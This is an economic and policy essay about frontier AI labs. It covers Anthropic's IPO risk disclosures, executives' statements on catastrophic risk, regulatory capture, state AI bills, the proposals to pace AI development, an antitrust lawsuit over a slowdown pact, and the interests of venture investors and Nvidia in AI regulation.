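Securities law gives companies a strong reason to disclose too much, because an extra paragraph of warning costs almost nothing compared with the damages they could owe for leaving it out. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares in an offering can sue if the company left out a material fact, without proving that it meant to deceive them. Their damages depend mainly on how far the shares have fallen below the offer price. Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83. If an AI accident later drove the price to $60 and a court found that the company had failed to disclose the danger, the buyers could claim up to 980 million × $23, or about $22.5 billion.

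Anthropic was also unusually exposed to legal risk. Its chief executive had publicly discussed a 10 to 25 per cent chance of catastrophe, so a lawyer suing the company would find it easy to prove that it knew of the danger. Earlier warnings therefore made later ones legally prudent, whatever the executives felt about them. Business journalists were already treating such talk as a problem for Anthropic's lawyers before the filing appeared. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) called it "a doozy of a risk factor" and included a list of joke disclosures.

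The law can't be the whole explanation, because SpaceX listed under the same rules. It had absorbed Musk's lab xAI by then, and Musk has made predictions much like Amodei's. But SpaceX also launches rockets and runs a satellite network, so an AI disaster would threaten less of its business. It is hard to tell how much of Anthropic's extra caution came from conviction and how much from its lawyers.

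### What the $83 price can show

Anthropic expected to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, but sold 980 million at $83, about 12 per cent above the middle of the range, and raised $81 billion (Krudy, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*). The offering valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, up from $965 billion in a private funding round in May. The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November, fell to around $97 within half an hour and closed there, 17 per cent above the offer price. The Nasdaq Composite index lost 2.3 per cent that day (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat*).

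These figures show that a company can warn of human extinction in its prospectus and still raise $81 billion, but not that the warning helped. Anthropic set the price range after it had published the prospectus, so the bankers and investors who settled on $70 to $78 already knew about the warning. The final price was $5 above the top of the range because the bankers had underestimated demand, and nothing suggests that the extra demand came from the warning.

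Revenue was a more obvious cause of the $83 share price than the warnings. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that revenue reached $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier. Seven strategic partners, including Google and Nvidia, also agreed to buy $26 billion of non-voting stock at the offer price. But investors were worried about a leadership scandal at Nvidia and opposition to data centres. *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the company's value fell far short of the $2 trillion originally anticipated. Anyone who credits the warnings for the share price should be equally ready to blame them for this shortfall of about half a trillion dollars.

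Investors who turned down the shares gave ordinary reasons. Will Hobbs, chief investment officer of the wealth manager Brooks Macdonald, told Krudy that the valuation was too high given the uncertainty about the size of the market and Anthropic's defences against competitors.

Nobody can say what Anthropic's shares would have sold for if its chief executive had never mentioned extinction, because there is no other company with the same models and revenue to compare it with.

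### Share prices after a warning

Another approach would be to look at how a company's value changes just after an executive says something alarming. Two events from September 2026 are promising cases. Amodei warned that within six to twelve months AI could be able to lead a swarm of agents that takes over the entire internet, and he called for the industry to slow down. Later that month, Reuters relayed a report that OpenAI had dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*). A senior safety official there said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

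Neither company had a listed share price at the time. Microsoft and SoftBank own large stakes in OpenAI, as Amazon and Google do in Anthropic, but too many other things affect their share prices to isolate the effect of a warning. Anthropic's valuation rose by more than half between May and November, so the September warning didn't ruin the offering, though it could still have had a smaller effect in either direction. Before Anthropic listed, prediction markets implied a value for the company, and Mowshowitz used them to estimate that disappointing third-quarter revenue had lowered that value by about 4 per cent. The same method might give a rough estimate of the September warning's effect.

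Anthropic is now listed, but its share price is so volatile that the effect of a warning would be hard to detect. On 4 December the shares rose 10.98 per cent to $91.88 (EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading* (2026)). Suppose the price typically moves by 6 per cent a day for unrelated reasons, and a warning moves it by 1 per cent. After *n* warnings, the average movement has a standard error of 6/√*n* percentage points. An analyst would need 144 warnings, each on a separate day, to reduce that to half a percentage point, which is small enough for the effect to stand out clearly. An effect worth $200 million to a large shareholder could therefore go undetected for years.

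The timing of the September warning gives a little more evidence about Amodei's motives. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft of its offering documents. Lansing suggests that Amodei couldn't have denied safety concerns when Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned over safety, went public, because the draft on file confirmed them. This may explain why Amodei didn't contradict Coxon, but not why he volunteered a frightening prediction with a date at a stage when lawyers usually want executives to say as little as possible.

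The company had done something similar in June. Three days after the confidential filing, its research institute published a paper saying that the world should keep the option to slow or pause frontier AI development. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, another Substack essay, argues against dismissing this as hypocrisy, because one of Anthropic's safety positions had already hurt the company that spring.

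Calling for the whole industry to slow down still hurts Anthropic's business less than slowing down alone would. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic won't slow its own development unless its competitors do the same. OpenAI's decision to shelve a finished model is harder to explain as marketing, since the company gave up a product while its rivals kept theirs. But releasing a badly behaved model could also have embarrassed OpenAI and driven away customers.

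### What five executives said before and after

If warnings are marketing for young firms, executives can be expected to warn loudly while they need money and attention and go quiet once they have both. They can also be expected to go quiet as their stakes grow if warnings mostly cost money. The two claims differ mainly about the early years, when the warnings might have been either advertising or conviction.

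| Executive | Earlier statement | What changed | Later statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | February 2015: superhuman AI is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" | He co-founded OpenAI in December 2015 and has led it since 2019 | November 2023: "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct" |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | October 2023: a 10 to 25 per cent chance of catastrophe on the scale of civilisation | Anthropic's value rose from about $4 billion to $1.5 trillion | September 2026: agents could take over the internet within a year |
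| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | About 2012: told Musk that AI could threaten humanity, according to Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson | Google bought DeepMind in 2014 | July 2025: the risk is "definitely non-zero" and "probably non-negligible" |
| Elon Musk, xAI | August 2014: AI is "potentially more dangerous than nukes" | He founded xAI in 2023 | March 2024: a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI ends humanity |
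| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | 2016: fear of an AI takeover is "more hysterical" than valid | Meta set up a superintelligence lab in 2025 | July 2025: superintelligence will raise "novel safety concerns" |

Until 2024, Altman's record best fits the expected pattern, in which executives become steadily less candid about risk as the money grows. In June 2015 he joked that AI would probably lead to the end of the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime. In May 2023 he signed the one-sentence statement on extinction, but his September 2024 essay on the coming "Intelligence Age" didn't mention extinction. By then OpenAI no longer needed fear to attract money. He may also have changed his mind, since the chatbots of those years mostly did what users asked. His financial stake was also complicated, since he told the US Senate in 2023 that he owned no equity in OpenAI. And in September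 2026, with a listing planned for the following year, he backed Amodei's call for a slowdown (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026), which the pattern would not predict.

Amodei changed his emphasis more than his estimate of the risk. In October 2024 he published a long essay on how well things could go, partly in response to his reputation as a "doomer", but in September 2025 he put the chance of things going really badly at 25 per cent, the top of his earlier range. His company's conduct may have changed more than his forecasts. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, points out that Anthropic had a binding safety commitment when it was worth $4 billion and removed it at $380 billion. The post explicitly doesn't claim that the higher valuation caused the change.

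Musk and Hassabis were worried about AI before they had much to gain from saying so, and both kept saying it afterwards. Selection would produce this pattern, since people who thought AI might be the most important and dangerous technology in history were more likely than others to start a company to build it. In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter asking labs to pause work on models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4, and he incorporated xAI the same month. A pause would have given his new company time to catch up. But he had been saying much the same since 2014, so his stake in xAI can't have created the view, though it may have affected when he pressed it.

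Zuckerberg moved slightly towards concern. In April 2024 he said that the next year's models wouldn't come near posing an existential risk, a more precise claim than "hysterical". The memo in which he mentioned novel safety concerns also said Meta would be careful about which models it released openly. Meta had given away its best models for years, and a safety argument is convenient for a company that wants to start charging for them.

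### Brand, customers and rank

Anthropic would now hurt itself by going quiet about catastrophic risk. It has recruited staff and won customers by promising to take the danger seriously, and both groups would wonder why if Amodei suddenly stopped mentioning it. Meta never made that promise, and it sells advertising to businesses that don't care whether it warns about extinction, so a warning from Zuckerberg would mostly bring scrutiny.

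Whether a lab gains from warning of catastrophe depends as much on its customers as on its brand. A lab that sells mostly to cautious companies can profit from a reputation for restraint if it talks about specific dangers and what it is doing about them. If a lab depends on defence contracts, the same reputation may make officials doubt whether it will do what they ask.

It is harder to tell how a lab's position in the race affects what it stands to gain. A pause that lets trailing labs catch up helps them and hurts the leader, while rules that keep every lab in its current position help the leader. Anthropic is near the front. Mowshowitz reports that its core business plan is to use AI to speed up its own research, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Rules limiting that kind of research would undermine the plan. Anthropic acknowledges in the prospectus that the measures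 it advocates could "slow our growth relative to competitors".

OpenAI's prospectus should provide the first useful comparison, because OpenAI also sells little besides frontier AI and is subject to the same securities law, but its brand depends less on caution. If its prospectus also warns of existential risk, Anthropic's warning will look more like legal routine and less like a sales pitch.

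## Why frontier labs and venture investors want different rules

Several frontier labs have asked governments to regulate them, and venture capitalists accuse them of doing so to keep competitors out. Both groups own shares in AI companies, so both gain if the industry succeeds. But the same rule can cost a large company almost nothing and a small one a great deal, which helps explain why they disagree.

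### How a rule can help the companies that pay for it

In "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that companies often want regulation and know how to get it. A government can give an industry money, keep out newcomers, suppress substitutes or fix prices. Stigler noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated US airlines, had not let a new trunk airline start since 1938, and that butter producers would like the state to suppress margarine. Economists now call this general idea regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase in the article.

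A history of the theory in ProMarket (2021) traces one step of it to the economist Mancur Olson: a few producers who each have a lot to gain will organise better than millions of consumers who each lose a little. Frontier labs and big venture capital firms are both small groups of that kind, so the theory suggests that AI will have two effective lobbies, but it doesn't predict which will win.

Stigler's most famous line is that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry", which another ProMarket essay calls an overclaim. The economist Sam Peltzman has defended a milder version. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports his point that a rule can make people safer and still reduce competition. Large drug companies can afford to prove that a new drug is safe and effective far more easily than small ones, and the costs of the 2010 Dodd-Frank banking reforms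 led many smaller banks to close or sell. So an AI law could favour the big labs and still be a good idea.

Steven Salop and David Scheffman described the mechanism in "Raising Rivals' Costs" (1983). Suppose a company sells *q* units, and a rule raises its cost per unit by Δ*c*. If the rule also weakens its rivals, the company may be able to charge Δ*p* more without selling any less. Its profit then changes by

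*q* × (Δ*p* − Δ*c*).

The company gains whenever its price rises by more than its own costs. Salop and Scheffman cite an older analysis of the US coal industry, in which large mechanised mines could profit from a wage increase they also had to pay, because it raised costs much more for small mines, which needed more workers per tonne.

Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, added a political explanation in the same year. His example was the ban on Sunday alcohol sales in some American states. Baptists campaigned for the bans because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers profited because the bans closed their legal competitors for a day. The bootleggers didn't have to say anything in public, since the Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the bans.

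Andreessen (2023) applied the phrase "Baptists and bootleggers" to AI in an essay arguing that the technology would save the world. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that he called fear of AI a "moral panic", in which the Baptists sincerely believe in the danger and the bootleggers take advantage of the hysteria. His bootleggers were chief executives who would make more money if regulation protected them from start-ups and open-source competitors. But a chief executive can believe in the danger and also profit from the regulation, so the same person can fit both labels. The labels also fit Andreessen's own side, where some people sincerely think that regulation will delay cures for diseases and others own shares in the companies it would slow down.

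### A rule that costs $20 million

If a rule required every AI developer to spend $20 million a year on testing, audits and paperwork, a lab with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.1 per cent of it on compliance. A start-up with revenue of $50 million would spend 40 per cent and would probably close.

If the rule let the lab raise its prices by 1 per cent without losing customers, the lab would earn an extra $200 million, or $180 million after the rule's $20 million cost. A price rise of just 0.1 per cent would cover that cost. The weak point of this argument is that the lab's main competitors are other labs, which can also afford $20 million. The rule helps the lab raise prices only if small companies were keeping them down. Small companies do that mostly by offering cheap services built on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

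If legislators exempt developers with revenue below $500 million, a threshold California uses in SB 53, the start-up pays nothing. The lab still pays its $20 million, but the rule no longer removes a competitor, so the lab loses its commercial reason to want it. An investor in the start-up can no longer say the rule will bankrupt the company, but may still have other reasons to object.

The most serious risk to start-ups exempt from the law is losing their supply of open-weight models. Many start-ups build on a free model from a much larger developer, which isn't exempt. That developer can't control what people do with a model after they download it, so it may stop releasing models if the law punishes it for misuse. If a start-up with $50 million in annual revenue then had to pay $10 million a year for access to a closed model, it would be spending 20 per cent of its revenue on that access.

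The start-up may also outgrow the exemption. At $500 million of revenue, the rule would cost it 4 per cent of revenue, which would cut its annual profit from $100 million to $80 million if its profit margin were 20 per cent. If investors valued it at 20 times its profit, it would be worth $400 million less. If it had a 5 per cent chance of growing that big, the expected loss to its owners today would be about $20 million. That matters to venture investors, who make most of their money on the few companies that grow that big. But the cost falls as a share of revenue as the company grows further, to only 0.4 per cent at $5 billion.

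Many start-ups eventually sell to a bigger company, which may offer less if it must make the start-up's models comply with the rule. This effect is probably small, because the buyer already has a compliance department.

Liability is a different problem, because people can sue a company of any size for harm it causes. A $50 million court award would take a year's revenue from the start-up and about a day's from the lab. Neither an exemption from safety paperwork nor scrapping the safety rule would protect the start-up from such a lawsuit.

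### What the companies said about four proposals

California's SB 1047 would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut the models down, and the state could have sued them over catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. SB 53, which he signed a year later, dropped the audits and most of the liability. It mainly requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

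New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53. Meanwhile, Congress considered pre-emption, the use of federal law to override state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

| Company | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | RAISE Act (2025) | Federal pre-emption (2025) |
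|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed | Asked California to accept compliance with federal or EU rules instead; welcomed the law after it passed | Supported the rewritten act | Asked the White House for it |
| Anthropic | Asked for changes, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Endorsed it three weeks before Newsom signed | Criticised the first version, supported the rewritten act | Opposed the ten-year ban |
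| Google | Opposed | Didn't endorse it; trade groups it belongs to opposed it | Didn't endorse it; trade groups it belongs to opposed it | Asked the White House for it |
| Meta | Opposed | Reportedly lobbied against it; called it a positive step after it passed | An alliance it co-founded campaigned against it | Reportedly lobbied for it |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed | Criticised it | Opposed | Supported |

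OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, as did Marc Andreessen's venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz. If these bills were a scheme by big companies to shut out small ones, the big companies should have supported them. Elon Musk supported SB 1047, although his own lab, xAI, was then well behind the leaders and would have had to comply. The investors also agreed with three of the four big companies on pre-emption, all except Anthropic.

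The theory of rivals' costs explains this fairly well. The bills exempted small developers, so the big companies would have paid for them without getting rid of any competition. SB 1047 also exposed them to lawsuits of unpredictable size, which are much worse for a large company than fixed paperwork costs. Their opposition is good evidence that they didn't expect these bills to protect them, and it counts against investors' claims that the bills would. It doesn't show that the companies would refuse a rule that did protect them. In May 2023 Sam Altman asked the US Senate for an agency to license the most powerful models, and the next month Time magazine reported that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to weaken its AI Act.

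Support that comes late or with conditions is harder to interpret. OpenAI welcomed SB 53 only after Newsom had signed it, when support carried no risk and it was too late for opposition to achieve anything. It backed the RAISE Act once New York had agreed to copy California's law. The big labs already had to meet California's requirements by then, so a similar second law would cost them little more, while a company that had not yet written a safety framework would have to do all the work from the beginning.

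Anthropic's support for SB 53 has a similar weakness. The company was already publishing a safety framework and reports on its models, so the law mostly required it to continue. Its competitors published frameworks too, but a legal duty would stop any of them from dropping theirs to save money. A company with high voluntary standards has a commercial reason to make them compulsory, even if it adopted them out of conviction.

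A company may also support a mild law to prevent a strict one. That would explain why the labs became more favorable to the bills as they were weakened, but the labs may also have sincerely believed that the earlier bills were badly written. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, complained in June 2025 that the first version of the RAISE Act could hurt smaller companies, which is the investors' usual argument. Alex Bores, one of the bill's sponsors, replied that it didn't apply to smaller companies.

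The investors' objections also changed when the bills exempted start-ups. After SB 53 passed, Collin McCune, who runs government affairs at Andreessen Horowitz, praised its provisions for start-ups but said that regulating how companies develop models would still entrench the biggest players. His objection is consistent with both concern about open-weight models and future growth and a general dislike of AI regulation, which the firm has also expressed by funding a super PAC, among other things.

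### Who would gain from pacing

Until late 2026 the labs mostly discussed disclosure rules, which burden them little. Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published on 12 September, proposes three steps that would burden them much more. Labs would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Democratic governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

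Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, sets out five principles for a US law. The law would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on using AI to build better AI, and pacing of the most advanced models. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that the speed limit would be a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help develop the next one. They also report that Amodei suggested the government could have the power to block training or releases.

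A slowdown could make the leading labs more profitable. Suppose, with invented figures, that a lab spends $10 billion on a model and earns $1.5 billion a month from it until a newer model replaces it. If that happens after six months, the lab earns $9 billion, which is $1 billion less than it spent. If every lab has to wait three more months to release its next model, the lab earns $13.5 billion, a profit of $3.5 billion. If only one lab waits, its customers still switch to a competitor's new model after six months, and it has nothing new to sell them. A lab would therefore want its competitors to slow down too, whether it cared about safety or profit.

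Thompson (2026) makes a broader version of this argument in *Frontier Overhangs*. He believes that concern about safety motivates Amodei, but says that slower progress would also ease several business problems that rapid improvement has created for the labs. Amodei himself writes that a coordinated strategy would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei wrote this.

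The labs wouldn't all gain equally. A compulsory wait would delay Anthropic, whose business plan depends on using AI to speed up its research, more than a competitor that does more of its research by hand. On the same day as Amodei's second essay, Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans, under which labs would have to prove their safeguards before each new threshold. Once several labs had reached such a limit, they would have to compete more on price and distribution. OpenAI might do well at that because so many people already use ChatGPT.

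Chinese labs would gain from a slowdown that bound only American ones. Amodei wants to keep US export controls on chips and, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also supports three bills meant to restrain China's AI development. These measures are the clearest case of raising rivals' costs in his programme, although his stated reason is to stop authoritarian states from building powerful AI first.

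### Objections to the pacing plan

The investor David Sacks, who has AI holdings and co-chairs President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, attacked both essays. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports his reply to the first. Sacks told the labs they could slow down whenever they liked, but should stop asking for an antitrust exemption "so you can form a cartel". He also opposed a government approval process and said that product liability already disciplines AI companies.

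The usual explanation is that no lab can risk slowing down alone. In July 2026, employees of several labs signed a statement that described "intense competitive pressure" against doing so. Anthropic has nevertheless slowed down a little on its own. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that it adopted a 14-day wait before a new model may help improve the next, and postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. The delay is a real disadvantage for a company competing with other labs. But 14 days is less than a quarter of even the shorter wait that Amodei wants the law to impose, and the difference roughly indicates how much less Anthropic will do alone than under a rule that also binds its competitors.

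Amodei's position doesn't fit the simplest account of regulatory capture, because he gave up two of the most valuable things a large company can get from regulation: a federal law that overrides state laws, and protection from lawsuits if it complies. As quoted by Mowshowitz, he wrote that federal law should mainly be a floor, that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that compliance should not protect companies from liability. "Mainly" and "most" leave room for exceptions, though, and he favours liability for companies that fail to take reasonable care. That standard is easier on companies than strict liability, where a victim doesn't have to prove carelessness.

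Sacks's own alternative of relying on lawsuits could favour large companies as much as an approval process would, because they can afford to pay large damages.

Sacks called the plan in the second essay obvious regulatory capture, because big labs can spread the fixed cost of compliance over a single family of models, while companies that make many small custom models can't. This is the 40 per cent problem from the invented example, and an exemption would mostly solve it. Amodei calls his plan frontier AI legislation, and a company that adapts a small model for hospital billing isn't at the frontier in any ordinary sense. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, particularly ones that people can download and strip of their safeguards. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he similarly faulted it for covering only the largest models. A law that covers more of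 the danger also has to cover more small companies, which makes Sacks's objection stronger.

Trump's complaint was almost the opposite of Sacks's. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that he asked why the industry's leaders wanted regulation that could drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". His administration later took Sacks's view. When AI companies approached Congress and regulators about an antitrust exemption, it called the bid "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to gain lasting protection against competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

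Some people who want more regulation are suspicious of the labs too. Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but asks whether the industry should police itself. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks Trump is a fool to say that no regulation is needed, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules. The labs' influence over the rules may soon matter more. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that federal legislation has largely stalled under the Republicans but that the incoming Democratic leaders want a bill. A company that expects regulation has a good reason to publish draft rules early.

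Some of the people most worried about catastrophe think the plan is too weak. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. He wants a pause on AI research and development as soon as possible, which Amodei calls infeasible and undesirable. One would expect a worried executive with a company to run to take Amodei's position, but many people without shares in a lab also think a pause is unrealistic.

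Leicht (2026) writes in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody has settled what pacing means, so opponents attack proposals that supporters never made, and supporters promise benefits that may not arrive. This also makes it harder to estimate who would gain, because a 90-day wait, a cap on capabilities and a government veto over training would help different companies.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

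On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they accuse the companies of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products and want an injunction and triple damages.

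Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Competitors most often break it by fixing prices or by agreeing to produce less, which raises prices. The subscribers apply the same reasoning to quality. AI companies compete largely by releasing better models, so if they agree to release them more slowly, a customer who still pays $20 a month gets less for the money than they would under competition, which is economically similar to a price rise.

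Each company is free to slow down on its own, and the plaintiffs say they don't object to that. They therefore have to prove an agreement, and they rely almost entirely on public statements to do so. Amodei proposed a slowdown, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis responded favourably the same day. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow waiver from antitrust law. Altman then said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one, and a day later its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs argue that the request for a waiver shows the companies knew they had a legal problem, and that carrying on without one shows intent.

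They don't claim the companies' safety fears are fake, and they may not need to. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from bidding against each other on price. The engineers argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, and the court held that competitors can't defend such an agreement by saying competition itself is harmful. A lab that sincerely fears a catastrophe could lose on the same grounds.

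The case has weaknesses. Praising a competitor's essay isn't obviously an agreement to do what it proposes, and the subscribers would have to show that they would otherwise have got better models sooner. Companies can also cooperate on safety without agreeing to slow down, for example by sharing test results. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller thinks the labs have more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests.

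The plaintiffs also accept that the companies may ask Congress for regulation or for an exemption. The Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying since the 1960s, even when companies lobby to hurt their competitors. The labs therefore have a legal reason to seek a slowdown through legislation, because a private agreement to slow down could cost them triple damages. That reason applies whether they fear a catastrophe or want to keep selling their current models for longer.

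## What accelerationist investors and chip sellers stand to lose

Investors who attack the labs' proposals usually say they are defending start-ups. But a venture capital firm owns small stakes in many companies, so some rules matter more to the firm than to most of the founders it backs.

### How a venture fund makes money

A venture firm raises a fund from pension funds, university endowments and rich families, and uses it to buy shares in young companies. It usually charges a management fee of about 2 per cent of the fund each year and keeps about 20 per cent of any profit, a share known as carried interest. Andreessen Horowitz raised $15 billion in January 2026. At the usual rate, the fees would be about $300 million a year regardless of how the investments performed, so the firm gains when optimism about technology helps it raise money, as well as when the technology succeeds.

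Venture funds make most of their profit from a few companies. In 2016 Benedict Evans, then at Andreessen Horowitz, published figures from Horsley Bridge, which invests in venture funds, on investments made between 1985 and 2014. About half returned less than they cost. About 6 per cent returned at least ten times their cost, and these produced about 60 per cent of total returns.

Suppose a $1 billion fund backs 40 companies. Two of them return $1.2 billion each, and the other 38 return $600 million between them. The fund makes a profit of $2 billion, and the firm that runs it keeps a fifth, or $400 million. If a new law ruined one of the two big winners, the profit would fall to $800 million and the firm's share to $160 million, 60 per cent less. So the firm has good reason to fight a rule that would hurt only one company in 40, if that company might be a big winner.

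### Delay, liability and extinction

Delay hurts investors because a fund normally has about ten years to buy and sell its investments, and its backers look at the annual return. A fund that triples its money in eight years earns 14.7 per cent a year. If tripling takes ten years, the fund earns 11.6 per cent, and the firm will find it harder to raise the next one. But a slowdown that bound only frontier labs might help some start-ups. A company that sells legal software built on someone else's model always risks losing its customers to the next model, and a longer wait for that model gives the company more time to establish itself.

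Liability can't cost shareholders more than they invested. Suppose a start-up worth $50 million has a 1 per cent chance of causing a $1 billion accident, which it could prevent by spending $2 million. The precaution would save the public $10 million on average but the owners only $500,000 (1 per cent of $50 million), so the owners would be better off without it. A tougher liability law wouldn't change this, because the company can't pay more than it has. Liability matters much more once a company is worth billions, and a fund depends on companies of that size for its profit. Sacks's argument that product liability already disciplines AI companies is therefore least convincing for the small companies he wants to protect.

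The risk of human extinction barely affects the choice between AI shares and other investments. Suppose an investor expects AI shares to return five times her money and bonds to return twice her money if there is no catastrophe. If she then puts the chance of extinction at 30 per cent, the expected returns fall to 3.5 and 1.4 times. AI shares are still 2.5 times as good as bonds, because extinction would make both worthless. A law that slows AI down would lower the return on the shares but not on the bonds. An investor who thought only about relative returns would therefore care a lot about regulation and not at all about extinction. This also makes owning AI shares weak evidence that someone's P(doom) is low.

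### Andreessen Horowitz's AI holdings

Andreessen Horowitz managed at least $90 billion in early 2026 and had listed more than 1,000 companies on its website the previous November. It presents itself as the defender of "Little Tech" against large incumbents. Many of its AI holdings fit that description, such as the voice company ElevenLabs. It has also been one of the main backers of Mistral, a French lab known for open-weight models, and in 2025 it led a $2 billion first round for Thinking Machines Lab, founded by former OpenAI staff.

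The firm campaigns against entrenching the biggest AI companies, but it also profits when at least two of them do well. It bought OpenAI shares in 2023 and joined a 2024 funding round for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Forbes put the firm's stake in the coding tool Cursor at 10 per cent, worth about $6 billion, and SpaceX bought Cursor in June 2026, paying entirely in SpaceX shares.

A fund that invests in both AI labs and start-ups may side with either, depending on the rule. Suppose, with invented figures, that a fund owns 0.5 per cent of a lab worth $850 billion and 10 per cent of each of 50 start-ups worth $400 million each. Its stake in the lab is worth $4.25 billion and its start-up stakes are worth $2 billion in total. If a pause halved every AI company's value, the fund would lose about $2.1 billion on the lab and $1 billion on the start-ups, so it would oppose the pause mostly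 because of its stake in the lab.

If limits on open-weight models forced each start-up to pay the lab an extra $10 million a year for access to a closed model, the start-ups would lose $500 million a year in total. The fund's share of that loss would be $50 million, while its share of the lab's extra revenue would be only $2.5 million. The fund would therefore benefit from defending open-weight models, even though two-thirds of its AI money is in the lab. Andreessen Horowitz's defence of open-weight models fits its financial interest. Its opposition to a general slowdown does too, though start-ups have little to do with that.

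### Nvidia

Nvidia sells most of the chips that frontier labs use. Its revenue was about $216 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2026, and roughly nine-tenths of that came from data centres. Labs rush to buy chips because they fear falling behind each other, so an agreement that eased that fear would probably reduce orders. The effect of a 60 to 90 day wait between models is less clear, because labs would still need chips to serve customers and run safety tests. A cap on computing power would be much worse for Nvidia.

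Three days after Dario Amodei published his call for a slowdown, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, responded at a conference in San Francisco. Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026) relays a Guardian report that Huang told companies to "run as fast as you can". He said new regulations weren't necessary and that companies should wait to release a product until they know it is safe. Huang's alternative would cost Nvidia very little, because labs buy chips long before they decide whether to release a model. The day before Huang's remarks, President Trump had phoned him while he was on stage at another event, called the growing concern about AI a "hoax" and said that a slowdown would only benefit China.

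Nvidia also owns stakes in some of its customers. It agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic in 2025 and $30 billion in OpenAI in early 2026. If a coordinated slowdown made those labs more profitable, Nvidia would gain something as a shareholder, but its annual chip sales are worth several times both investments combined. Export controls, which Amodei wants to keep, hurt Nvidia directly. When the US government required a licence for one of its China-market chips in April 2025, the company took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and orders it could no longer use.

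Not every executive with a large stake in AI takes Huang's position. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, which owns a large part of OpenAI, wasn't worried about human-level AI in 2023, but he endorsed broader third-party testing in an internal memo in September 2026.

### Leading the Future

The investors' main political group is Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums independently of candidates). It launched in August 2025 and supports light regulation and a single national standard for AI. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave at least $25 million, according to election filings cited in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026)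 also lists the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, the investor Ron Conway and the AI company Perplexity as backers.

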